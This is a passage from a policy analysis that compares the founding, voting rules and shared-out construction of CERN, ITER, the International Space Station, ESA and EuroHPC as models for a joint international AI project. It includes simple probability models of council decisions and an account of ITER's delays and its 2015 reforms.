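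The drawback is a weaker commitment. The partners promised to follow the agreement only as far as their existing laws allowed, and some European states could not sign even that for constitutional reasons. The 1988 version of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Arrangement Concerning Application of the Space Station Intergovernmental Agreement* let a state leave on 60 days' notice, and the 1998 version required 120 days. A state leaving a joint AI project could take its knowledge of the training methods, and perhaps a copy of the weights, more easily than a partner leaving the space station could have taken its module. The other members would therefore want stricter terms on leaving.

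The United States can avoid a two-thirds vote in the Senate by concluding an executive agreement, which the president approves without submitting it as a treaty. It did this for the space station. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the agreement bound the United States as firmly as a treaty, but American negotiators could not accept anything that required a change in American law. A joint AI project that needed an exemption from American export controls might therefore not fit into an executive agreement. Congress can also still ask to be involved. It gave itself 120 days to review the ITER text, and the review took up much of the time between initialling and signature.

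Registering a company under the host state's law takes weeks. The SKA's members set up an English company in 2011, the ESS started as a Swedish one, and European XFEL is still a German one. Such a company can hire staff and sign contracts at once, but it normally pays tax and is subject to the host's courts. Its shareholders can also stop paying more easily than the parties to a treaty can. The SKA's members later spent more than five years negotiating a treaty, while the company's engineers worked on the design of the telescopes.

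The European Union can also create a body without a new treaty, because member states have already ratified the treaties that EU law rests on. The EU's Council can set up a joint undertaking by regulation. EuroHPC, which is a joint undertaking, legally existed nine months after the Commission proposed it, but the Commission ran it for almost two more years before it could manage its own budget and staff. The Centre for Future Generations recommends the same legal form for its AI laboratory, on the advice of a legal study that it commissioned.

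Holger Hoos and a colleague at CAIRNE, the network formerly called CLAIRE, object to such shortcuts. They argue that CERN owes its success partly to its treaty, which gave it legitimacy, stable long-term funding and independence from any single government or from the Commission (Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*). They may be right about CERN, but its success alone doesn't show how much the treaty contributed. Stable funding is worth less to an AI project if the amount is too small after two years. Independence matters more, but a project could start as a company or a joint undertaking and negotiate a treaty later, as the SKA did.

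Finally, members can start building before the agreement is signed or in force. Workers broke ground for European XFEL ten months before the governments signed its convention. The first module of the space station went into orbit in November 1998, ten months after the signing, and crews had been living aboard for almost five months when the agreement entered into force. Whoever pays for the early work risks the others dropping out or using the money already spent as a reason to ask for better terms. Starting early is easiest when one member is rich and committed enough to go first.

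### Founding times in model generations

The median time from formal talks to founding in the table is five years and three months. At a rate of about one leading model every 90 days, OpenAI or Anthropic could release 21 models in that time. Either company could release 11 in the two years and nine months CERN took, six during the dispute over ITER's site alone, and three in the nine months EuroHPC took.

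| Founding time | Leading models from one developer | Growth in the cost of a frontier training run at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC, 9 months | 3 | 1.9 times |
| CERN, 2 years 9 months | 11 | 11 times |
| Median of the seven, 5 years 3 months | 21 | 99 times |

The shortcuts make a large difference even if costs do not keep growing at that rate for five years. CERN's provisional council first met less than five months after formal talks began, which is enough time for one or two new models, and the European Future AI Initiative plans to start work about as quickly after its launch. A joint AI project that began this way could train models while its members were still negotiating the permanent treaty, if they were willing to pay for the work before every parliament had voted.

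## How councils vote

A council's voting rules determine how many governments must agree to a decision. Most organisations require more agreement when a decision commits members to pay or is hard to undo, and less when it is routine. They leave the smallest decisions to management. The table compares the voting rules of CERN, ITER, the European Space Agency (ESA) and EuroHPC.

| Organisation | How votes are divided | All members must agree on | A higher majority decides | A lower majority decides |
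|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One per state | New members, changes to the treaty | Programmes, budget, director-general, contribution scale (two-thirds) | Everything else |
| ITER | By contribution, if consensus fails | Director-general, total budget, cost shares, new members | (The council's own rules set the threshold for weighted votes) | |
| ESA | One per state | Resources for the next five years | Budgets, director-general (two-thirds) | Which programmes to accept |
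| EuroHPC | Half to the European Commission, half to the states | Nothing | Sites and purchases of supercomputers | Staff, administrative budget |

### Four sets of rules

CERN's council decides by simple majority unless its convention says otherwise. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires two-thirds of all member states to approve a new programme, to appoint or dismiss the director-general, or to set the scale of contributions. With 25 members, that means 17 yes votes, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote. The annual budget needs only two-thirds of those present and voting. The director-general runs the laboratory within that budget, but can't move money from one heading to another without the Finance Committee, on which every member state sits.

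ITER's members gave themselves more vetoes. Their treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), requires unanimity on matters including the total budget, the division of costs, the main management structure and the choice of director-general. Members must first seek consensus on the annual budget, senior appointments and yearly updates to the project plan. If they fail, they vote, with weights that reflect their contributions. Decisions on safety and licensing also need the consent of the EU as host. The director-general hires and supervises ordinary staff, obtains permits and checks the quality of components, but can change who supplies which part only with the consent of the council and the members concerned.

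ESA requires unanimity less often. Under its convention, every member must agree on the level of resources for basic activities and the science programme over the next five years, which the council resets about every three years. A majority of all members can then approve the activities themselves, and two-thirds can adopt the annual budget. Larger programmes, such as rockets, are optional. A state that formally declares itself not interested in one neither pays for it nor votes on it, so it has little reason to stop the others. The director-general may take "all measures necessary" to manage the agency and appoints all staff except the senior ones.

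EuroHPC has the most complicated rules of the four. According to its statutes on EUR-Lex, the Commission holds half of the votes on the governing board, so nothing passes without it. The states share the other half under rules that vary by subject. On administrative matters they have equal votes. On where to put a supercomputer, the states in favour must make up at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries and 65 per cent of those countries' population. States vote in proportion to their contributions to a machine only when the board launches a tender for it, picks the winning bid, or later sells or transfers it. Those decisions need 75 per cent of all votes, including the Commission's half.

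A state that pays more than half of the national share of a machine therefore has more than a quarter of all votes. That state can block the purchase alone, or approve it with the Commission even if all the other states object. The executive director signs the contracts, but only after the board has approved both the tender and the winning bid.

In January 2026 the EU added rules for its planned AI gigafactories that let managers decide far more themselves. EuroHPC's board still uses the 55 and 65 per cent rule to select the consortium that will build and run each gigafactory. After that, according to the amendment on EUR-Lex, the consortium needs prior approval from the paying governments only for access agreements with foreign customers that might affect EU security, major changes in ownership or finances, and a significant change of purpose. A gigafactory's managers could probably double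 an order of chips without asking any government, while the same request for one of EuroHPC's own supercomputers would have to go to its board twice.

### Why councils seldom use a bare majority

Councils often look for more agreement than their rules require. In practice, CERN's council aims for a consensus as close as possible to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. A CERN paper (2007) describes consensus as "desirable" even for choosing the chairs of the council's committees, which takes only a simple majority. ITER's treaty and EuroHPC's statutes require an attempt at consensus.

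Avoiding a vote makes sense for governments that expect to deal with one another for decades. A delegate who outvotes a colleague this year may be in the minority next year, and the losing country still has to send its money. The formal voting rule still matters, because a delegate who knows that the others could call a vote and win has a reason to settle. It matters less if delegates doubt that the others would call one.

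Scheduling also adds delay. Under CERN's *Council rules of procedure*, the council sets the dates of its ordinary sessions two years ahead if possible, and it normally meets in person. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 less than two years ago.

### Decision costs and veto players

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why a rational person would ever accept a rule weaker than unanimity. Their answer is in two chapters, *The Costs of Decision-Making* and *The Rule of Unanimity*, both free to read on the website Econlib. Suppose that a group has *N* members and that *k* of them must agree before it acts. Each member then expects to bear two costs. The external cost, *C*(*k*), is the harm from decisions that the others impose on it. This falls as *k* rises and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The decision cost, *D*(*k*), is the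 time and effort spent on reaching agreement, and it rises with *k*. The best rule is the one that minimises

*C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

and it can be different for each kind of decision.

The difficulty of reaching a decision rises most steeply just before unanimity. If everyone has to agree, each member can hold out for the whole gain from the deal. If 80 per cent is enough, a stubborn member risks being left out, because the others can find the missing vote elsewhere. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this with towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Winning over 80 per cent of the owners is much easier than winning over all of them. Decisions are easiest to reach when one person makes them, which is the economic case for a strong director-general, but members will accept this only where a bad decision would not hurt them much.

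Buchanan and Tullock expect groups with very different members to bargain longest and to fear majority decisions most. By their theory, a joint AI project with such members would insist on near-unanimity even though reaching it would take especially long. They advise such groups to decide fewer things together.

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their aims grow further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. An additional veto player may make no difference if it wants much the same as an existing one. A council of ten like-minded states can therefore decide faster than a council of three rivals.

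Tsebelis takes no side on whether change should be easy. People who like the status quo will want change to be hard, while people who dislike it or face a sudden outside shock will want change to be easy. In frontier AI, such shocks come every few months. If a council fails to agree on a new training method, the old plan stays in force, though it may have become worse since the members adopted it.

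One way to compare voting thresholds is to count the combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal. When the EU had 15 members, its Council of Ministers had 32,768 possible combinations, and Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, found that about 8 per cent of them could pass a proposal. After the EU grew to 25 members, the figure fell to 3.6 per cent. By the same count, the figure is 5.4 per cent under CERN's two-thirds rule and 0.8 per cent, or one combination in 128, under unanimity among ITER's seven members. Tsebelis warns that this method ignores what members want. Even if few combinations can pass a proposal, a winning coalition may form almost every time if its members usually agree.

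### Two simple models

Assuming that members usually like what the council proposes gives more realistic odds. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* members accept is then *pⁿ*. If *p* = 0.95, the chance of unanimous acceptance is 70 per cent with 7 members and 25 per cent with 27.

A second model concerns time. Suppose that each member has to consult its ministries, and that replies arrive at random (following an exponential distribution) after three weeks on average, again independently. While *m* replies are outstanding, the next one takes 3/*m* weeks on average. The expected wait for all seven is therefore

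3 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 7.8 weeks

The last reply alone accounts for three of those weeks. The table adds a two-thirds rule for comparison.

| Members | Votes needed | Chance of passing if *p* = 0.95 | Chance of passing if *p* = 0.80 | Average wait for that many replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 70% | 21% | 7.8 weeks |
| 7 | 5 | 99.6% | 85% | 3.3 weeks |
| 27 | 27 | 25% | 0.2% | 11.7 weeks |
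| 27 | 18 | over 99.9% | 97% | 3.2 weeks |

Under a two-thirds rule, it hardly matters whether the council has 7 members or 27, but under unanimity the larger council waits four weeks longer and fails far more often. The risk of at least one failure grows with the number of decisions. If a model cycle needed four unanimous decisions from seven members, all four would pass at the first attempt only 24 per cent of the time, even with *p* at 0.95.

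The assumption of independence is too strong. Governments talk to one another before they vote, and smaller states often wait to see what the largest will do. The EU's vote on the gigafactory rules is an example. The Council of the European Union's note *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026) records that the Commission sent its proposal on 15 July 2025. The written vote opened on 15 January 2026 and closed the next day with every delegation in favour, according to the Council. Under the first model, the chance of 27 independent governments all voting in favour would be one in four.

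But by late 2025 negotiators had already strengthened the safeguards against outside companies and adjusted the states' voting rights, and the Council of the European Union (2025) reported that the delegations supported the compromise. The vote took a day, but the whole procedure took six months. The first model is therefore too pessimistic about the final vote, while the second leaves out the time governments spend changing a proposal until everyone can accept it.

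### The vote on the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's approval of the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 is a useful test because the rules did not require unanimity and the dates are on record. The council had resolved in December 1991 that the collider was the right next machine. Chris Llewellyn Smith, who became director-general in 1994, asked the members to approve it that year, according to CERN. On 15 April, 18 of the 19 members voted for a resolution supporting it and one abstained (CERN, 1994). That resolution did not yet approve construction.

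In June the council's president, Hubert Curien, called a vote among the countries that were ready to decide. CERN lists 17 in favour, though five of them, including Italy and the Netherlands, still had to ask their governments to confirm. Germany and Britain were not ready. The delegates left the session formally open so that they could finish it later.

Under the convention, 13 of the 19 members had to approve a new programme or a change to an existing one. The council had 12 firm votes in June, one too few, but would have had 17 once the five governments confirmed theirs. It could then have gone ahead without Germany and Britain, but it waited until December.

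The dispute was about money. In July a British minister told the House of Lords that the two countries wanted an extra contribution from the host states, France and Switzerland, according to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament. In November another minister gave the sum as 290 million Swiss francs, a tenth of the construction cost of 2.9 billion (Hansard, 1994). The British government argued that hosts normally paid this share because they benefited most.

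On 16 December the council approved the collider by consensus, as CERN (1994) announced. Germany and Britain got much of what they wanted. According to Europhysics News (1995), the hosts' contributions came to about 200 million francs. The members' payments would not rise with inflation for three years, and would then rise by only 1 per cent a year. Germany kept a discount until the end of 1998. Future financial decisions would need a "double majority", which usually means a majority of states that also account for most of the money or population.

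The bargain also affected the engineering. CERN's *LHC Milestones* explains that the council decided to build the machine in two stages to avoid a larger budget. It would start at a lower energy in 2004 and reach full energy in 2008, unless a 1997 review found enough progress and enough money from non-members to build it in one stage.

Buchanan and Tullock's account of holdouts fits this episode well, but the convention's voting threshold does not explain the delay. The other members could have managed without the votes of Germany and Britain, but could not easily have replaced their large contributions. CERN's convention lets a member leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so either country could have left and stopped contributing if outvoted. In Tsebelis's terms, both were veto players in practice, though no rule made them so. Their objections were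 not independent, since they shared a complaint and dropped it at the same time. This is one case, and a council might more readily outvote a large contributor on something cheaper.

The six-month delay from June to December mattered little for a machine due in 2004. A leading AI developer would now release about two models in that time.

### The case for unanimity

A veto protects members that would otherwise lose. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of companies drawing oil from one underground pool. All of them gain from a limit on drilling, but a majority may set quotas that suit everyone except a company with better equipment. If the quotas need unanimous approval, the others have to compensate that company to get its vote. ITER's members similarly gave Japan contracts and posts in return for dropping its bid to host the reactor.

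In a joint AI project, requiring every member's consent would be most valuable for irreversible decisions. If the majority released a model's weights and the outvoted states turned out to be right about the danger, nobody could take the weights back. A deadlock over a release would also be fairly harmless, because the weights would stay where they are until the members agreed. The same rule would work poorly for deciding whether to restart a failing training run, because the chips would stand idle in the meantime.

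Unanimity also helps to keep members paying, because a government that has agreed to a budget finds it harder to complain about the cost. This matters because some organisations are easy to leave. EuroHPC's members can leave on six months' notice, although they remain liable for commitments the organisation has already made. Weighted votes can also reassure the largest contributors. Intelsat tied votes to investment, and one proposal for a joint AI project would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes.

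Finally, a state may refuse to join without a veto, and states rarely give up voting power once they have it. Under a 2001 treaty, Spain and Poland each had 27 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers, only two fewer than Germany, which had about twice the population of either. In 2003 the two countries blocked a convention's proposal to drop these weighted votes. Tsebelis calculates that about 10 per cent of possible coalitions could pass a proposal under the 2004 compromise, compared with 22.5 per cent under the convention's plan. The founders of a joint AI project therefore can't count on relaxing vetoes after granting them.

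ESA's arrangement is probably the best model, because its members agree unanimously on how much to spend and then decide by majority how to spend it. Its five-year budgets would need changing for a joint frontier lab, because training costs could grow nearly fourteenfold in the three years that ESA's members wait before reviewing the total. The lab's members would have to agree at the outset on steeply rising contributions or let a majority raise them later.

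## Work shared out among members: ITER and the International Space Station

Once members agree how much each will contribute, they must decide what form the contributions will take. ITER's members chose to build most of the reactor's parts at home and send them to France. Europe bears 45.6 per cent of the construction cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, but little of this reaches the project as money, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The space station's partners also build their own parts, and they trade services with one another to avoid paying cash. Both projects ran many years late, though only some of that delay came from sharing out the work.

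### How a contribution in kind works

Each ITER member has a domestic agency that buys that member's share of the machine. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, is in Barcelona. The central organisation in France specifies a package of parts and signs an agreement with the agency that will supply it. The agency then hires manufacturers, usually in its own country, and pays them. The central organisation credits the member as the work passes agreed milestones, and assembles the parts when they arrive.

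The credits are in "ITER units of account", a virtual currency whose units are each worth 1,000 US dollars at 1989 prices. The members agreed in advance how many units each package would earn, whatever it ended up costing. Finance ministries therefore don't have to argue about whether a Japanese factory charges more than a Russian one, and each member pays for its own overruns.

One drawback is that nobody can say reliably what ITER costs. In 2014 the American energy department's estimates for its own 9.1 per cent share ranged from 3.9 to 6.5 billion dollars, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014), which implies 43 to 71 billion dollars for the whole machine. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the whole project at 22 billion euros. Yet the EU's auditors put Europe's contribution alone at 25.8 billion, 4.2 billion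 more than before, as Feore reported in *Brussels bets on fusion power* (2026). The figures probably use different price levels and cover different periods, but the members have no common accounts that would reconcile them.

Members also join to learn how to make the parts. Six ITER members produced superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and Europe and Japan split the work of winding it into coils. One or two suppliers would probably have been cheaper, but the other members would then have paid for the technology without learning how to make it. The drawback of sharing the knowledge is that more parts from different factories have to fit together.

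### Why design changes are hard

Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general in 2015, described the problem that year in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, using the example of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. The vessel consists of nine sectors, and at that time Europe was to make seven and South Korea two. Each member had its own manufacturing methods and margins for error, and had to build mock-ups to prove that its methods worked. The central organisation would then have to join the sectors into one airtight ring.

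A change to one component often forced changes to others, which led to an "almost endless to-and-fro" between the central organisation, the members and their suppliers. Bigot put the cost at tens of millions of euros. The director-general could not order a factory to change a part, because the factory's contract was with the domestic agency. The agency received a fixed credit for the part, and its government did not want to pay more.

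Some arithmetic shows why the agencies resisted. Suppose that a change would cost one member *c* and save the project as a whole *s*. With a common budget, the change is worth making whenever *s* is greater than *c*. If the member has to pay for the change itself and receives only its share *a* of the saving, it gains only if

*a* × *s* > *c*

The saving has to be 11 times the cost for a member with a 9.1 per cent share, and 2.2 times the cost for Europe. Many sensible changes will fall short of these thresholds, and the project then has to bargain over compensation for each one. A shared reserve would remove the problem, because the centre could pay the supplier for the change. ITER had no such reserve in its first years.

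Even ITER's buildings, which Europe supplies, depended on other members' designs. Fusion for Energy's *Annual Report 2013* explains that the central organisation had to finish designing the whole main complex before construction could begin. The builders needed to know the weight and position of equipment that seven members were still designing. Fusion for Energy expected to complete the complex in 2016. Assembly of the reactor inside it began in 2020.

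### Four schedules

ITER has had four main schedules since its members signed the treaty. "First plasma" is the first time the machine heats gas enough to strip electrons from its atoms. The most important experiments come later and use deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily.

| Year of schedule | First plasma | Deuterium-tritium operation | Years from schedule to first plasma |
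|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | early 2020s | 10 |
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 9 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 10 |

Each new schedule put first plasma nine or ten years away. (Physics Today dates the 2019 target to 2008, but the council formally adopted it in 2010.) The last row makes the most recent delay look worse than it is, because the 2016 plan allowed for a brief test of an incomplete machine in 2025, while the 2024 plan goes straight to research with a more complete one. The start of operation with deuterium and tritium moved by only four years.

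### The 2013 assessment and the reforms of 2015

The ITER treaty requires an outside assessment of the project's management every two years. For the third, the council hired the firm of William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories. The council did not publish the result, but The New Yorker obtained the summary around the time it ran Khatchadourian's *A Star in a Bottle* (2014), a long report on the project. Madia's team warned that ITER was "in a malaise and could drift out of control".

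According to Physics Today, the team's main criticisms were that the leadership was weak and showed no urgency, that the project had no realistic schedule, and that the central staff did not see their success as dependent on that of the domestic agencies. The team made 11 recommendations, including replacing the director-general, cutting the number of senior managers and getting the council to behave like a board of directors. An Indian-led team had raised many of the same problems in 2011, so the council had known about them for two years.

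Some of the trouble went back to the bargain over the site, which let Japan name the first director-general. The members then let Japan name the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidate regardless of nationality. The council's American chair, Robert Iotti, replied that Motojima had been free to do so but had not always resisted political pressure. It is hard to tell from outside who was right, but on either account governments were influencing appointments that the director-general should have made.

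The lack of a schedule also made it harder to get money. In 2014 the US administration asked Congress for 150 million dollars for ITER, down from the 199 million Congress had provided the year before. An energy department official justified the lower request by saying that the project had no schedule. The head of the American ITER office warned that the smaller sum would delay the project further.

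In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to all 11 recommendations, as ITER (2014) announced. The most important changes came a year later with Bigot. The council gave the director-general the power to make technical decisions that bound the domestic agencies, and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. Bigot set up an executive board with the heads of the seven agencies and put central and agency staff into joint teams for the most troublesome parts of the machine. He also stopped further changes to finished designs.

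These reforms seem to have worked, at least for a while. In April 2016 the council accepted an independent review that found "tangible, on-schedule project performance", according to Fusion Power Associates (2016), an American fusion advocacy group. The members also became more willing to transfer work to one another. Europe's factories had fallen behind on the vacuum vessel, so South Korea took over two of Europe's sectors and ended up making four of the vessel's nine.

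The reforms gave Bigot no control over how much the members paid. The council told him to finish the new schedule with "the known constraints of the Members" in mind, which in practice meant their budgets. This is one reason the 2016 plan left ten years between first plasma and the deuterium-tritium experiments.

### Cracked pipes and ill-fitting edges

Project leaders warned as early as 2020 that they would miss the 2025 date (*ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*, Physics Today, 2023). In 2022, inspectors found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, the silver-coated panels that keep heat away from the magnets. They also found that the edges of the vessel sectors did not match well enough for welding. According to the investment magazine Mugglehead (2026), all nine sectors had the fault to some degree, and crews had to take one module back out of the pit and dismantle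 it.

The repairs took three years. ITER sent most of the shield panels to India, where the company INOX-CVA removed about 11 kilometres of piping and ground off a tonne of silver, because chlorine residues had caused the cracks. That work finished in July 2026, ahead of schedule, and repairs to the last vessel sector ended in September, according to ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026). Fusion for Energy's *ITER’s Vacuum Vessel comes together* (2026) describes how technicians shaved metal off the high spots on the sectors' edges and used a purpose-built robot to fill the low ones.

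In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator also refused to let ITER begin welding the vessel, because it wanted better answers about radiation shielding, the load on the foundations and the poor fit of the sectors. Claessens (2022), a former head of communications at ITER and now one of its sharpest critics, took the regulator's concerns as evidence of serious mismanagement. Relations have since improved, and in June 2026 the council welcomed the regulator's agreement to exempt the vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

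### ITER in late 2026

Crews have been installing repaired modules since April 2025. On 25 and 26 November 2026 they lowered the seventh of nine into the pit, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Nuclear Engineering International reported in the summer that ITER expected to place the last module in mid-2027 instead of December. ITER now hopes to do so in early spring. By the end of June the project had reached 192 of its main milestones, against 188 planned, according to ITER's *Millions of data points, one successful lift* (2026).

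Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general since 2022, reports "unprecedented schedule and cost efficiency" in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025). He credits a reorganisation, changes to large contracts, the repairs and better relations with the regulator. The progress is real, but ITER is measuring it against a plan it wrote after discovering the faults. ITER was also on schedule in the spring of 2016, but its leaders abandoned that schedule's target date four years later.

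ITER's latest difficulty is a budget shortfall. In June 2026 the council told Barabaschi to plan for a gap of about 170 million euros a year, or 20 per cent of the central organisation's income, because several members expected to pay less cash through 2028. The figures come from Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter in which three trade unions protested against the resulting redundancies. The unions are not neutral, but they quote the figures from the director-general's message to staff. Managers put off work on about 20 systems and planned to cut 6 to 8 per cent of posts. Dismissal notices went out on 31 July, five weeks after the council's instruction, so the council can evidently act quickly to cut spending.

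Members had noted only seven months earlier that the project was ahead of schedule. Despite this good performance, their budgets left it short of cash, and parts contributed in kind could not make up the difference because the central organisation needs money to pay the people who assemble them. The managers mainly postponed work that could wait, and they hope to catch up before 2029. The unions object that the people who knew how to do that work have left without training successors.

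Contributions in kind help to hold a membership together. Russia still has a role in ITER despite the EU's sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September. Russian factories delivered one of the reactor's ring-shaped magnets after the invasion of Ukraine, and replacing it would have taken years. People may see this as resilience or dependence, according to their view of the member concerned.

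### How much of ITER's delay came from governance

Between 2006 and 2016, the planned date of ITER's first plasma moved back nine years. This delay came before Covid-19 disrupted industry and before anyone discovered the faults that later stopped assembly. The members had agreed to build the machine before its design was complete, and then gave the central organisation too little authority to complete it. Governance probably accounts for most of the delay, but not all of it, because any owner would have struggled to finish the design of a machine that nobody had built before.

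The later delay had different causes. In ITER's annual report for 2023, the council's chair blamed supply problems during the Covid-19 pandemic, late first-of-a-kind components, difficulties with assembly, and faults in the vessel sectors and cooling pipes. The chair had an obvious reason not to blame the council, but the details mostly support this explanation. South Korea made all the thermal shield panels, so their cracks cannot have come from dividing the job among members. Both European and Korean vessel sectors had bad edges. Using two sets of methods made the sectors harder to fit together, but a single manufacturer might well have made similar mistakes.

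Nationally owned machines have had comparable trouble. The National Ignition Facility, a giant American laser for fusion research, involved only one government but still opened several years late, in 2009, at about three times its original cost. A joint AI project would not have to weld a 5,000-tonne steel chamber under a nuclear regulator's supervision, but it could repeat the mistakes of ITER's first decade. Those mistakes came from the agreement among ITER's members and would arise with any product that needed frequent changes.

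### The space station's lead partner

The space station's partners dealt with the problem of authority by putting the United States in charge. In the 1998 treaty, published by the Department of Justice Canada, they agreed to cooperate "under the lead role of the United States for overall management and coordination". Each agency still pays for and manages its own modules, but NASA sets the overall requirements, the safety rules and the standards for connecting modules.

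NASA and ESA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) puts the treaty into practice for Europe. A board of the agencies tries to reach consensus, and if it can't in the time available, its NASA chair decides. The chair's decision may not take away rights the memorandum gives a partner. The other partners could accept NASA's final say because NASA was paying by far the most and its shuttles would carry most of the modules into orbit.

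The treaty asks partners to exchange goods and services rather than money. NASA launched Europe's laboratory, Columbus, and Europe supplied two connecting modules in return. Europe also owes 8.3 per cent of the shared running costs outside the Russian part of the station. It covered this share first with five cargo flights, and later by building the part of NASA's Orion spacecraft that supplies power and propulsion. This arrangement let European governments spend almost all of their contribution in Europe. The trades took years to negotiate and deliver, but a partner could redesign its own module without asking the others as long as the connections stayed the same.

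### What the lead-partner rule did not prevent

The rule did not keep costs down. President Reagan proposed the station in 1984 at a price of 8 billion dollars and wanted it built within a decade. By 1993 NASA had spent more than 10 billion dollars, mostly on successive designs, and had launched nothing. It then estimated that a simpler station would cost 17.4 billion. By 2001 the estimate had passed 30 billion. These are American figures and exclude the shuttle flights. The growth came largely from NASA's own programme, over which the partners had little influence.

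NASA also could not make another government pay. Russia had agreed to supply the service module, Zvezda, which contained the first living quarters and the engines that would keep the station in orbit. NASA expected it in April 1998, but the Russian government repeatedly failed to pay the manufacturer, and Zvezda did not reach orbit until July 2000. For more than a year and a half, the station consisted of two modules that no crew could live in. At the current pace, a leading AI developer would release about nine models during a 27-month delay like this one.

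NASA's authority did help it limit the damage. It rearranged the order of assembly, paid for a substitute module that could at least have kept the station in orbit, and bought research time from the Russian space agency to get cash to the manufacturer. NASA had also chosen to pay for the station's first module, Zarya, although a Russian factory built it. Zarya was ready long before Zvezda, and NASA delayed Zarya's launch so that it would not wait too long in orbit alone. The two modules make a fair comparison because the same Russian industry built both and the main difference was who paid.

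Partners had less protection against the leader. In 2001, to save money, NASA dropped the module and the rescue craft that would have allowed a larger crew. The station had a crew of three or fewer until 2009, which left little time for European and Japanese experiments. In 2005 NASA cancelled a centrifuge that Japan had been building in return for the launch of its laboratory. The Columbia accident in 2003 also delayed the European and Japanese laboratories for years, because the partners relied on NASA's shuttles to launch them. American export controls made the partners' daily work with NASA harder.

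Still, the station has worked for a quarter of a century, and its modules fit together, partly because its builders could draw on earlier stations, especially Russia's Mir. The lead partner could also settle a technical disagreement in the time available, which ITER's director-general could not do before 2015.

### Which parts of an AI project members could share out

Judging by the space station and ITER, members can safely supply a part if the project can go on without it for a while and if changes elsewhere don't force its maker to redo it. Data meets both conditions fairly well. Governments could license newspapers and books in their own languages, digitise archives or collect scientific measurements. If a dataset arrived after the main training run had begun, the developers could use it in later training or save it for the next model. They would have to be free to reject poor data, even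 if a minister had already announced the contribution.

Evaluation is also suitable for dividing among members. One member's institute could test models for hacking skill, for instance, while another looked at biological weapons or at performance in smaller languages. Each could prepare its tests long before the model was ready. Members could prepare practice tasks for reinforcement learning in the same way, such as programming problems with answers that can be checked automatically. The arrangement would fail if every institute had to approve a release, because the slowest one would then determine the date.

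Members could use spare computing power for small experiments, producing synthetic training data and running finished models for users. A single centre can do any of these jobs, and another can take over if that centre fails. The 100 million GPU-hours that members of the European Future AI Initiative have promised would suit such work much better than one very large training run.

The main training run is different because its chips have to stay synchronised. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and late in training it processed 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. On about 16,000 GPUs, a step of that size takes roughly six seconds. The GPUs have to combine their results before the next step, so a slow or broken group delays all the others. Newer methods let distant sites exchange results less often, and Google has trained models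 across several data centres. But Google owns those data centres and can change the hardware or software in any of them without negotiating.

If each centre belonged to a different member, one member would have to pay for changes that benefited all of them, as with ITER's design changes. Suppose the researchers wanted one centre to replace its network equipment to speed up the run. A member with a tenth share in the project that paid for the replacement would gain only if the total benefit was more than ten times the cost. A common reserve could pay for it, as at ITER after 2015, but somebody would still need authority to shut the centre down for the work.

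It would be even harder to divide the core research team. Suppose one country designed the model's structure, a second chose the training method and a third decided on the mixture of data. The best choice for each depends on the other two, and the best choices change with every round of experiments. Members could still contribute people if the research director picked them and could move them between tasks. Motojima's complaint about appointments suggests that the founders should write these powers into the agreement.

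A lead partner could settle disputes about methods, but it would have no more power than NASA had to make another government pay. If a member promised to provide the main computing centre as its contribution in kind and its parliament then cut the budget, the training run could not start, just as no crew could move into the station without Zvezda. The lead partner would need a second centre available or enough cash to rent one.

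## Cash, a director with authority and one site: CERN

CERN's members contribute almost entirely in cash, which the laboratory uses to buy parts and employ the people who assemble them at one site on the Franco-Swiss border. CERN's engineers can therefore change a design by renegotiating with a supplier, whereas ITER's engineers also had to persuade the supplier's government.

### How CERN calculates contributions

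CERN's convention ties each member's share to its net national income, which is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year after an allowance for worn-out buildings and machinery. If *Yᵢ* is member *i*'s average income over three recent years, its share is

*sᵢ* = *Yᵢ* / (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Yₙ*)

CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017) shows how a member's share is calculated. Germany's income in 2013, 2014 and 2015 was 2,594, 2,647 and 2,417 billion Swiss francs at each year's exchange rate, an average of 2,553 billion. The average for all members together was 12,423 billion, so Germany's share was 20.5 per cent. German income grew in euros in 2015 but fell in francs because the franc rose sharply that year, and averaging over three years reduced the effect. The 2026 figures below come from CERN's list of this year's contributions.

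| Member | Average income, 2013–2015 (billion francs) | Share in 2018 | Share in 2026 | Payment in 2026 (million francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
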